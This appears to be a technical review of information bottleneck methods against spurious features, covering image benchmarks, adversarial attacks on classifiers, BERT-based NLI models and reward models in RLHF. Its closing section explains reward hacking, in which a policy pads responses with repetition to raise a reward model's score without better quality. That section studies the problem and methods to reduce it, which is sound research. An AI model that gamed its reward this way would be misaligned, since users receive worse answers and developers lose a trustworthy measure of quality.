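Ahuja and colleagues also tested two sets of photographs. In one, built from the COCO collection, each of ten object classes has a background color that appears in 80% of its training images, and the test backgrounds have colors that never occur in training. Adding the bottleneck raised accuracy from 22.7% to 31.7% for ERM and from 18.5% to 25.1% for IRM. They used fixed penalty weights, so tuning on the test distribution can't explain the gain.

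The other set, Terra Incognita, contains pictures of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. The background at each location hardly changes, so a network can associate a place with the animals common there. The researchers trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, L100, where the bottleneck raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.4%. Accuracy depends on which location is used for testing. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the same 49.8% for ERM at L100 but an average of 46.1% over all four locations.

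*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes new runs of both bottleneck methods. ERM with the bottleneck scored 56.5% at L100, almost exactly its old score, but ERM alone now reached 52.4%.

| Test (new runs, 2026) | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terra Incognita, L100 only | 52.4% | 56.5% | 45.3% |
| Terra Incognita, average of four locations | 49.0% | 50.3% | 42.8% |
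| OfficeHome, average of four domains | 67.1% | 65.6% | 58.1% |

The gain of 6.6 points at one location thus shrinks to 1.3 points over all four. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the bottleneck lowers accuracy. The same paper lists the older 56.4% as if it were an average over locations, which makes the original result look stronger than it was.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on five datasets from DomainBed, a widely used suite in which models are trained on several kinds of image and tested on another. IRM with the bottleneck averaged 62.6% accuracy, against 63.3% for ERM. The 62.6% may be too high, because it includes 70.9% on OfficeHome, the same figure the paper gives for a version with averaged weights. The 2026 run reached only 58.1% on OfficeHome, and using that number would lower the average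 to 60.0%.

Their most useful experiment varied the strength of the bottleneck on PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Bottleneck weight | Photos | Sketches | Average of four styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.7% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 44.1% | 75.8% |

Each column gives accuracy on a style that was absent from training. Strong compression barely reduced accuracy on photos but nearly halved it on sketches. Vuong and colleagues argue that, with few training domains, the most compressed code that still predicts well tends to keep simple features, such as textures and backgrounds, and lose shape. The sketch result is consistent with this, since sketches have little texture or color. But sketches differ from photos in many ways at once, so the result doesn't show which feature the network kept.

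*Towards Modality Generalization* (2024), a benchmark on types of data absent from training, also includes ERM with the bottleneck. This method averaged 9.6% accuracy in one group of tests, compared with 7.7% for ERM alone, and 19.5% in another, compared with 11.2%. At such low accuracies, an advantage over ERM is weak evidence that the model has found a core feature.

### Attacks and the problem of hidden gradients

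Other studies cite resistance to adversarial attacks as evidence that a bottleneck makes models more reliable. These attacks make small changes to an image, chosen to make a particular model fail. Resisting them is a different problem from avoiding reliance on spurious features. The color-only digit classifier would be fairly hard to attack, because the attacker would have to recolor the digit, but it still fails when the colors reverse.

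Alemi and colleagues attacked their VIB models with two methods. One of them, a strong optimization-based attack, reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits to 0%, while VIB models stayed significantly more accurate over a broad range of β. On ImageNet, attempts to make the networks label 30 images as "soccer ball" always succeeded on the ordinary networks but failed on the VIB network in 13 cases. Fooling the VIB network also took changes about three times as large as those needed for the original pretrained network.

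Those 13 cases are a weak success, since the attack changed the VIB's answer to a wrong label in all 30. Alemi and colleagues call this "partial" robustness. On MNIST, they also found surprising robustness when β was close to zero, which they attributed to the Gaussian encoder and the classifier together behaving approximately like a quadratic function. If they are right, part of the robustness came from the architecture rather than compression.

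Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the loss is flat or jagged around an image, the gradient may not lead to a damaging change even when one is nearby. Researchers call this **gradient obfuscation**. The model looks robust because the attack fails to find the damaging change.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, a retest that Alemi co-authored. They allowed a one-step attack to change every MNIST pixel by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn any image solid gray. No classifier should exceed 10% accuracy under that limit, yet some VIB models did. With a smaller limit, they ran a 40-step attack from many random starting points, and accuracy fell toward zero as they added starts.

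Korshunova and colleagues also tested the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Under their strongest combination of attacks, ordinary networks scored zero and the best CEB model reached 15.8%, though the CEB results depended heavily on the random seed. The best model's loss landscape was flat in a way that would mislead gradient-based attacks. Some CEB models did significantly better than the ordinary ones, so gradient obfuscation may not fully explain their apparent robustness, but the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated how robust bottleneck models are.

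A later defense can pass the usual checks for gradient obfuscation and still rely on it. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) reports four such checks for its method, for example that a weak attack does less damage than a strong one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defense with trained noise that passes the standard list even though its robustness comes mainly from obfuscation. The paper recommends adding attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Alemi and colleagues had averaged over 12 draws in their attacks, but Korshunova and colleagues still broke similar models, so the attack also needs enough steps and starting points.

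### A weaker feature that a VIB kept

Korshunova and colleagues also ran a small experiment directly relevant to spurious features. Each input consists of two numbers. The first lies between 0 and 10 for one class and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

The first number is a fully informative core feature, and an ideal code would keep only its sign, which takes 1 bit. Yet a simple VIB classifier also used the second number. Changing only that number by 1, up or down, made the classifier less accurate.

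Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including stochastic gradient descent, the approximate loss and the competition between its two terms. The noise could also contribute, because a noisy code may not preserve the sign of the first number when that number is close to zero, and the second number then supplies the missing information. The example is tiny, but unlike the experiments with a variance penalty, it tests a VIB with a redundant feature. The VIB did not remove that feature, although the ideal objective would.

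### Corrupted images

Corruptions such as blur, snow or heavy compression damage an image in ways that don't depend on the model or the label. Fischer proposed that models generalize poorly partly because they retain too much information about the training data. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, he and Alemi tested this idea on ImageNet with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. They chose the compression weight for the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) by accuracy on clean images, and the CEB lowered the error on corrupted images across the architectures they tried.

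On CIFAR-10, a lightly compressed model had an overall corruption score of 61.2 and a strongly compressed one had 52.0 (lower is better). Both models had trained on some changes in brightness and contrast, which are among the corruptions, so these scores aren't comparable with those in other papers.

Gradient obfuscation can't inflate these results, because no attacker searches for the corruption. The CEB adds noise only during training, so the gain doesn't come from averaging over random predictions at test time. For both reasons, the corruption results are better evidence than the attack results that the network changed in a useful way. But blur affects core and spurious features alike and leaves the relation between background and label unchanged, so a model could get better at classifying blurred cows while still relying on the grass behind them.

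ImageNet-A comes closer to testing reliance on spurious features. It contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that exploit common weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as reliance on textures that often accompany a label. The CEB reduced the error from 96.8% to 94.9% with the smallest network and no extra data augmentation, and from 86.2% to 83.7% with the largest network and augmentation. Without the CEB, using the larger network and augmentation together lowered the error by 10.6 points, several times the reduction from the CEB. The photographs are also difficult for many different reasons, so the CEB's gain can't be attributed to less reliance on texture.

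### Methods with more information about the shift

IRM, which uses environment labels, raised accuracy on the two-color digits from 17% to 67%, though only after tuning on reversed colors. On natural images, it has often lowered accuracy. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports lower accuracy for IRM than for ERM on all four of its datasets, for example 38.7% against 47.2% on Terra Incognita.

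GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever group of training examples currently has the highest loss. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports 84.4% on PACS for GroupDRO and 85.5% for ERM. On DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, drawings and other styles, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 33.3% for GroupDRO and 40.9% for ERM. These scores don't show whether group labels help against a known shortcut, because the groups in DomainBed are whole domains, such as all the cartoons, and the labels don't separate examples with a spurious feature from those without it.

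Labels for the feature itself help much more. In the two-color task, a researcher who knows every digit's color can weight the training images so that red and green are equally common under each label. Color then carries no information about the label, while shape still carries 0.19 bits. The ideal bottleneck, which favored color before the weighting, would now keep only shape at any β below 0.19. With plenty of data, such balancing could achieve roughly what the oracles do, 70.4% on the two-color digits and 99.0% on the ten-color ones.

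Real data is harder to balance when few examples break the spurious correlation. In the ten-color task, only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a mismatched color, and balancing would require giving them 90% of the total weight. The researcher must also know beforehand that color is the spurious feature, which the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

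## Fine-tuned text classifiers and dataset bias

Text datasets rarely record which shortcuts each example contains, so researchers usually test classifiers under distribution shift on other datasets for the same task. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a VIB on SNLI or MNLI, two large NLI datasets, and measured its accuracy on 15 NLI test sets, most of them from other sources. The hypotheses in both training sets contain strong cues to the label. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis labels 62% of SNLI pairs and 53% of MNLI pairs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among the three labels.

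### A bottleneck on BERT's sentence vector

The bottleneck is a standard Gaussian VIB between BERT's sentence vector and the classifier, with a code of 12 to 384 dimensions. Training updates BERT, the bottleneck and the classifier together. The bottleneck adds 1.2% to the parameters and 3.8% to the training time.

The compression weight β grows with each epoch, or pass through the training data. In the NLI experiments, it could reach at most 0.0025 after 25 epochs. At that value, an ideal bottleneck keeps any feature that adds more than 0.0025 bits about the label per bit of input information, so it discards only features that are almost completely redundant. In the earlier invented example, negation adds about 0.1 bits for 0.83 bits of input, which is far above this threshold. The penalty may matter more late in training, when the classifier fits its examples so well that the cross-entropy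 is also close to zero.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues designed the method mainly for small datasets. The table shows its accuracy gains over ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points, on test data from the same source as the training data.

| Training examples | SNLI | MNLI | IMDB | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | +2.7 | +3.7 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| 1,000 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
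| 6,000 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

The bottleneck's advantage mostly fades as the training data grow. We would expect this if the bottleneck suppresses accidental correlations, which are common in a small sample and average out in a larger one. Dataset bias doesn't average out. For example, negation predicts "contradiction" as well in 500,000 SNLI pairs as in 500. These results are therefore evidence of less overfitting, but not of less reliance on spurious features.

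### Transfer to other NLI datasets

For the transfer tests, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the models trained on 6,000 examples, about 1% of SNLI or 1.5% of MNLI. The table gives the change in accuracy from adding the VIB, in percentage points, for the test sets with the largest gains and losses.

| Test set | Trained on SNLI | Trained on MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADD1 | +5.9 | +16.8 |
| SPR | +15.5 | +6.5 |
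| SciTail | +12.5 | +3.1 |
| SICK | +6.2 | +10.0 |
| JOCI | +8.6 | +8.3 |
| DPR | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| MPE | −0.2 | −4.8 |
| Average of all 15 | +5.5 | +3.8 |

With either training set, the VIB improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 test sets. Weight decay, the best of the other regularizers, gained only about 1 point on average.

Some of the gains may come from predicting entailment more or less often, rather than from comparing the two sentences better. Several test sets have only two labels, so the researchers merged some predictions, for example by counting both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "not entailed". On these test sets, such a shift alone can raise accuracy. After training on MNLI, ordinary BERT, BERT with weight decay and BERT with the VIB all scored exactly 49.95% on DPR, which suggests that all three gave the same answer for every pair. On SPR, the two VIB models scored 65.7% and 65.6%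 despite their different training data. The paper doesn't compare these scores with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so it isn't clear how much of the 15.5-point gain on SPR reflects better reasoning.

The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI are a better test of known shortcuts, because they contain only pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If the VIB reduces reliance on the hypothesis, it should help more on the hard pairs than on the full test set.

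| Test data | Trained on SNLI: all pairs | Trained on SNLI: hard pairs | Trained on MNLI: all pairs | Trained on MNLI: hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | +1.3 | +2.6 | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| MNLI | +5.0 | +6.9 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched topics | +4.4 | +6.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

For models trained on SNLI, the VIB helps more on the hard pairs, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. For models trained on MNLI, it helps slightly less on them in all three cases, which looks like a general improvement rather than reduced reliance on the hypothesis. SNLI has stronger hypothesis cues, so the bottleneck may have had more to remove. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs for these tests, so differences of this size are uncertain.

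### Tuning and ablation

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing the settings separately for each test set, using labeled development data from the same source. They chose among 22 combinations of K and β for the VIB and seven strengths of weight decay, while ordinary BERT had no comparable setting. If the 22 models differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points on the target data, picking the best one would gain nearly 4 points even if compression didn't help. The actual spread is unknown, and weight decay gained only 1 point from its seven choices, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement. But a user who faces an unforeseen shift has no labeled examples of it to tune on.

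The gains could also come from the additional layers. To check this, the researchers trained the same network with β = 0 on three small tasks from the GLUE benchmark. This setting removes any incentive to add noise and leaves an ordinary network that reduces the dimension of the sentence vector.

| Task and measure | BERT | Extra layers, β = 0 | VIB | Share of the gain without compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
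| RTE (entailment), accuracy | 67.9 | 69.6 | 70.5 | 65% |
| MRPC (paraphrase), accuracy | 87.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 54% |
| STS-B (similarity), correlation × 100 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 80% |

The extra layers account for more than half of the gain on every task, and the compression penalty adds only 0.5 to 0.9 points. On RTE, the penalty adds 0.9 points, which is less than the β = 0 model's standard deviation of 1.3 over three runs. With the larger version of BERT, the total gain shrank from 1.4 to 0.6 points on MRPC and from 2.7 to 0.7 on STS-B, but stayed about the same on RTE.

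Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report this ablation only for GLUE, so we can't tell how much of the average transfer gains of 5.5 and 3.8 points came from compression, the extra layers or the tuning.

### The hypothesis-only probe

The same paper tested whether the bottleneck removes information about dataset bias from the representation. The researchers froze each trained encoder, gave it only hypotheses, and trained a new classifier to predict the label of the full pair. High accuracy would mean the representation still contains the hypothesis cues.

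| Accuracy on development data | SNLI | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis-only BERT, encoder also trained | 61.9% | 53.5% |
| Probe on ordinary BERT | 53.7% | 44.7% |
| Probe on BERT with VIB | 36.7% | 36.4% |

With the VIB, the probe is only about 3 points above guessing, and the researchers conclude that the method succeeded in reducing the biases.

A low score can also result from noise, because the researchers trained the probe on random draws from the encoder's distribution. Suppose one dimension of the code records a hypothesis cue with a mean of −0.5 or +0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single draw then matches the cue 69% of the time, the sign of the average of five draws 87% of the time, and the sign of the mean every time. The full model averages out the noise at test time, so it could use a cue that a probe on single draws would often miss.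 Running the probe on the means would help distinguish cues hidden by noise from cues that were removed.

Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the classifier also trained on noisy draws and still got 81.8% of SNLI pairs right. But the comparison with ordinary BERT has another problem, because BERT's sentence vector may contain many details of the hypothesis that a probe can recover but that have little influence on BERT's predictions. If the VIB removes those details, the probe's accuracy falls a lot while the model's reliance on shortcuts may hardly change. The modest results on the hard pairs are consistent with this.

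### Attacks that replace words

Other studies measure robustness with adversarial attacks. TextFooler, a widely used attack, deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It then replaces the most important words with similar ones, choosing those that lower confidence most. The attack can exploit a spurious feature, but it can also succeed because the model has rarely seen the replacement word.

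In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) put a bottleneck on the word vectors from BERT's embedding layer, before attention mixes them. In their preferred version, the noise has a fixed variance, and the penalty depends on the squared distances between the vectors of different words. Training therefore pulls the vectors closer together, so replacing one word with another changes the input less. This penalty is more like the variance penalty of Ahuja and colleagues than like a VIB, because the average squared distance between two independently chosen vectors is twice their total variance.

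InfoBERT also includes a regularizer that increases mutual information instead of reducing it. The method measures how much the loss changes when each word's vector is changed slightly. For NLI, it excludes the 10% of words that affect the loss most, as too vulnerable to attack, and the 50% that affect it least, as uninformative. It then increases the mutual information between the remaining words and the sentence vector.

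Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples people wrote to fool BERT and its later variant RoBERTa. The table gives results for the large version of BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI.

| Training method | Accuracy on ANLI | Accuracy on MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.5% | 86.7% |
| Bottleneck with learned variance | 27.1% | 83.1% |
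| Bottleneck with fixed variance | 27.7% | 85.9% |
| Only the regularizer on selected words | 28.0% | 86.6% |
| Fixed-variance bottleneck and regularizer | 29.2% | 85.9% |

The version with learned variance is closest to a VIB. It gained 0.6 points on ANLI and lost 3.6 on MNLI, and Wang and colleagues suspect the extra network it needs is hard to train. All five methods remain below the 33% expected from guessing.

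The results against TextFooler look much better, but the altered examples are especially hard for ordinary BERT because the researchers created them by attacking that model. On these SNLI examples, ordinary BERT scored 0% and InfoBERT 36.7%. The researchers created another set by attacking RoBERTa and tested both kinds of model on both sets.

| Model the attack targeted | Model tested | Ordinary fine-tuning | With InfoBERT |
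| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | BERT | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa | RoBERTa | 19.4% | 42.5% |
| BERT | RoBERTa | 56.6% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 44.9% | 45.4% |

On examples that targeted the other model, InfoBERT improved RoBERTa by only 3.2 points and BERT by 0.5. Much of the 36.7-point improvement therefore seems to come from testing a model that the attack had not targeted.

InfoBERT also raised RoBERTa's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 72.9 to 78.5 on reading passages with an added distracting sentence. This is closer to a test of shortcuts, since a model that matches words from the question may take its answer from the distracting sentence. But Wang and colleagues report the separate effects of the two regularizers only for ANLI, so it's unclear how much of this gain, if any, came from the bottleneck.

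In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) objected that a word's vector lacks the context needed to judge the word's relevance. They placed a Gaussian bottleneck after BERT's last layer, the same position Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose, but used a much larger β of 0.1. They also ran the attacks against each finished model, which avoids the problem with the fixed examples. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler attacks that could change at most 15% of the words.

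| Dataset | BERT | InfoBERT | Best adversarial training | Bottleneck after BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 25.3% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 37.6% |
| AG News (topics) | 9.1% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 0.8% | 32.2% | 48.2% | 52.2% |

Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary BERT's. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case disturbances to the word vectors, did slightly better than the bottleneck against another attack, BERT-Attack, on AG News and IMDB. Combining the bottleneck with one form of adversarial training gave the best result in every test.

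Zhang and colleagues also varied β on SST-2. Accuracy under attack rose as they increased β from zero and fell again when compression became too strong. This is better evidence for compression than the GLUE ablation, because the comparison at β = 0 measures the same kind of robustness as the main results. TextFooler doesn't follow gradients, so the flat loss surfaces that interfere with attacks on images are less of a concern. But it ranks words by changes in the model's confidence, and the bottleneck's noise could make that ranking unreliable if it stays on during the attack.

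The researchers measured how much each word contributed to the probability of the correct label, as evidence that the model had learned better features. Under attack, words that matched the sentence's sentiment contributed more with the bottleneck than without it. The researchers acknowledge that this score rises by definition when accuracy rises, so it adds little to the accuracy results.

Robustness to word substitution can also conflict with understanding. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the premise is "A young boy is playing in the sandy water", and TextFooler changed the hypothesis from "There is a boy in the water" to "There is a man in the water". BERT's answer changed from "entailment" to "contradiction". This seems reasonable, but the researchers list it as a valid attack and count the new answer as an error, so a model scores higher if its answer stays the same. In NLI,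 the correct label often depends on a single word, so making a model less sensitive to individual words could also weaken its use of the core feature.

### Sentiment toward one part of a sentence

In aspect-based sentiment analysis, a model might have to judge a restaurant review's opinion of the food while ignoring its opinion of the service. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Variational Information Bottleneck for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, give "never had" as an example of a spurious feature. The phrase often appears in positive reviews in the training data, so a model can learn to predict "positive" from those words without considering the aspect in question.

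They trained two versions of a BERT-based classifier together and used only one of them, the pruned network, for predictions. In this network, a learned noisy mask multiplies the output of each BERT layer. Each dimension of the mask has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the penalty on it is proportional to

log(1 + μ²/σ²).

A dimension with μ = 0 adds nothing to the penalty, and the method can remove it. Unlike the word masks of Chen and Ji, this mask is the same for every word and every sentence. It can remove a feature that has its own dimensions, but it cannot keep "never had" in one review and mask it in another. A contrastive loss also pulls the two networks' representations of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart.

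Chang and colleagues tested robustness on reviews altered to reverse the opinion on the target aspect, reverse the opinions on other aspects, or add aspects with the opposite sentiment.

| Test | Same classifier without the method | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered restaurant reviews | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Altered laptop reviews | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Trained on restaurants, tested on laptops | 74.3% | 77.4% |
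| Trained on laptops, tested on restaurants | 79.1% | 81.1% |

These tests are more relevant to spurious features than synonym attacks are. If the question is about the food, changing the opinion of the service shouldn't affect the answer, but changing the opinion of the food should reverse it. The model was least accurate when the target opinion changed, at 68.3% for restaurants and 60.1% for laptops. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of detecting a reversed opinion after small edits. They don't report the original classifier's accuracy on that subset, so we can't tell whether compression made the model better or worse at detecting the change.

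The method also improved accuracy on the rare "neutral" class in one restaurant dataset from 13% to 53%. That test set has only 30 neutral examples, so the gain is 12 more correct answers.

In an ablation on the ordinary test sets, the bottleneck without the contrastive loss added 1.3 to 2.0 points to the classifier's accuracy across five datasets. Chang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on the altered reviews or across domains, so the larger gains there can be attributed only to the combined method.

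### Counterexamples in the training data

Fine-tuned language models can become more robust to a shortcut without any bottleneck if their training data contain enough exceptions to it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied the MNLI shortcut of predicting entailment whenever two sentences share most of their words. They tested models on HANS, a dataset in which this rule often fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

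The standard BERT model scored 62.5% on HANS and the large version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%, while BERT without pretraining was at chance, 49.9%. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, but only 727 are counterexamples, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that shared the most words. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps models generalize from a few counterexamples but does not let them extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data.

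A bottleneck adds no counterexamples and gives no extra weight to the existing ones. A random sample of 6,000 MNLI pairs, the number in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' transfer tests, would contain about 11 of the 727 counterexamples. If the shortcut adds 3 nats to the loss on each, it raises the average loss by 0.0055 nats. At the β of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used, the compression penalty would cancel the benefit of avoiding that loss if handling the counterexamples required 0.055 more nats of rate. An encoder that already compares the sentences correctly needs no extra rate for the counterexamples, but the penalty doesn't help an encoder learn that comparison.

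Several changes to training helped with counterexamples. BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth epoch, although its accuracy on MNLI had stopped improving after three. Using development data from the training source to decide when to stop would therefore end training too early. Training on related tasks at the same time raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%, and its accuracy on a similar test for recognizing paraphrases from 36.1% to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 counterexamples from the paraphrase training data, accuracy on the paraphrase test fell back to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after removing 228 random examples. The additional tasks thus helped mainly by making better use of counterexamples in the original dataset.

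There is also evidence that models that rely on shortcuts have less varied internal representations. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, trained a small version of BERT on movie reviews in which adjectives such as "good" and "awful" matched the label to varying degrees. As the match became stronger, the model relied more on the adjectives and the entropy of its individual neurons fell. In other experiments, networks that had to memorize randomly assigned labels had higher entropy.

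If compression lowers this entropy, it may discourage memorization but also favor the kind of representation that Bansal and colleagues found in models with shortcuts. This would fit the VIB's gains on small datasets and its uneven results on the hard pairs. The connection is tentative because Bansal and colleagues used bins to measure the entropy of single neurons, whereas a VIB penalizes information about the input. They also didn't test whether lowering the entropy makes a model rely on shortcuts.

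## Reward models and reward hacking

A **reward model** scores a language model's responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring ones. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from human judgments. A reward model is much like the text classifiers above, but its distribution shift is harder to handle. Training makes any response that the reward model scores too highly more likely, so it leads the language model toward the reward model's mistakes, whereas an NLI classifier encounters difficult examples only by chance unless someone attacks it.

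### Learning from ranked pairs

For each prompt in the training data, an annotator has compared two responses and chosen the better one. Developers usually start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on example responses, and add a layer that outputs one number, the score s. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers response w to response l:

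P(w over l) = σ(s(w) − s(l)), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ).

Training minimizes the average of −ln P over all pairs. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

In the second stage, the language model, now called the **policy**, writes responses to new prompts, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

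### How length becomes a target

Annotators tend to choose the more informative response, which is usually also longer. A reward model can lower its loss by using either the information, a core feature, or the length, a spurious one. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe the same problem for formatting and for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user).

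Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each useful fact and 0.01 points for each word. The policy can gain a point by adding two useful facts or by adding 100 words of repetition. It soon runs out of useful facts, but it can keep repeating itself up to the length limit. Most of the increase in score then comes from padding, and the responses get worse. This is **reward hacking**, or overoptimization, in which the reward model's score rises without any improvement in the quality it is meant to measure.

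A reward model's slight reliance on length may hardly affect its accuracy on held-out pairs, since the longer response is often the better one there, but it can do great harm once a policy optimizes the score. A reward model therefore has to rely less on shortcuts than an ordinary classifier does, and accuracy on pairs from the same source is an even poorer way to detect them.

Whether compression can help depends on why length predicts the annotators' choices. If they judge only the content, the core feature is fully informative, and an ideal bottleneck drops length. If they pick the longer response whenever two seem equally good, the core feature is only partially informative, and the bottleneck may keep length. Real preference data probably contain both kinds of judgment.

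### A bottleneck inside the reward model

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) inserts a variational information bottleneck (VIB) between the language model and the reward score.

1. The language model reads the prompt with the chosen response and, separately, the prompt with the rejected one.
2. A linear layer turns each hidden state into K means and K standard deviations.
3. The program draws separate noise for each response, which gives the codes z_w and z_l.
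4. A small network g computes a score from each code.

The loss is

−ln σ(g(z_w) − g(z_l)) + β [D_KL(p(z|w) ‖ r(z)) + D_KL(p(z|l) ‖ r(z))],

where r(z) is the standard Gaussian prior. Both responses add to the penalty. Miao and colleagues start from an objective that penalizes only the surplus information, I(X;Z|Y), as in the conditional entropy bottleneck. But they then bound this surplus by the whole of I(X;Z), so what they train is an ordinary VIB with a ranking loss.

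InfoRM compares β values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 and codes of 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. The largest value of each gave the best results on prompts that test harmlessness. A β of 0.1 is 40 times the highest value that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used for NLI. If a reward model ranks 74% of pairs correctly, about InfoRM's accuracy on held-out pairs, its codes carry between 0.17 and 0.47 bits about the label, depending on how much its confidence varies. With a β of 0.1 and the loss as written, the codes for the two responses in a pair can have a combined rate of at most about 5 bits, because above that, codes that carry no information would give a lower loss.

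Such a penalty lets little irrelevant detail through, but it doesn't necessarily exclude length. As in the earlier example with a majority vote of shallow cues, the encoder can add quality and length into a single number before the bottleneck without using more bits. This weakness matters more here because a reward model outputs a single number anyway.

The paper also gives an upper bound on generalization error that grows with I(X;Z). Like the bounds discussed earlier, it doesn't cover distribution shift, such as the change in the policy's responses caused by reinforcement learning.

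### A simulated human judge

In real RLHF, nobody can check the true quality of every response during training. Miao and colleagues therefore followed earlier work and ran a simulation in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators. The gold model, which has 7 billion parameters and is based on the open chatbot Vicuna, ranked pairs of responses from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers flipped 25% of the rankings to imitate disagreement among annotators, trained reward models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on these rankings, and optimized the policy against them.

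With the standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the reward model's own score kept rising. Flipped labels made this much worse. With InfoRM, both scores rose throughout, with or without flipped labels. Adding the bottleneck helped more than enlarging the reward model.

The researchers trained all the reward models on responses to prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. When they trained the policy on prompts from a different collection, Flan, the standard reward model led to a much lower gold score, while InfoRM's result stayed fairly stable. They also tried adding a KL penalty to the standard reward model, with various weights. Increasing the weight to 0.001 made training more stable, but larger weights lowered the final gold score, and InfoRM did better at every weight they tried.

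This is the best evidence that the bottleneck reduces reward hacking, because the gold model defines the true objective in the simulation and the researchers could measure it directly. It is less informative about spurious features, because flipping labels weakens every cue, core or spurious, and creates no new shortcut. The experiment therefore tests resistance to noise, where a VIB has an obvious advantage as a regularizer. The gold model also learned from preference data and may favor long responses. If it does, the simulation counts length as quality and doesn't penalize a policy for padding its answers.

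### Tests with 7-billion-parameter models

For a more realistic test, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna with 7 billion parameters as both the policy and the basis of the reward model, and trained on human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained separate models on Reddit posts for a summarization task. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses, judging each pair twice, once in each order. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM's policy won and lost against each alternative. The rest were ties.

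| Opponent | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 57.0 / 16.0 | 57.1 / 16.6 | 48.9 / 20.2 | 73.1 / 9.5 |
| Standard reward model | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
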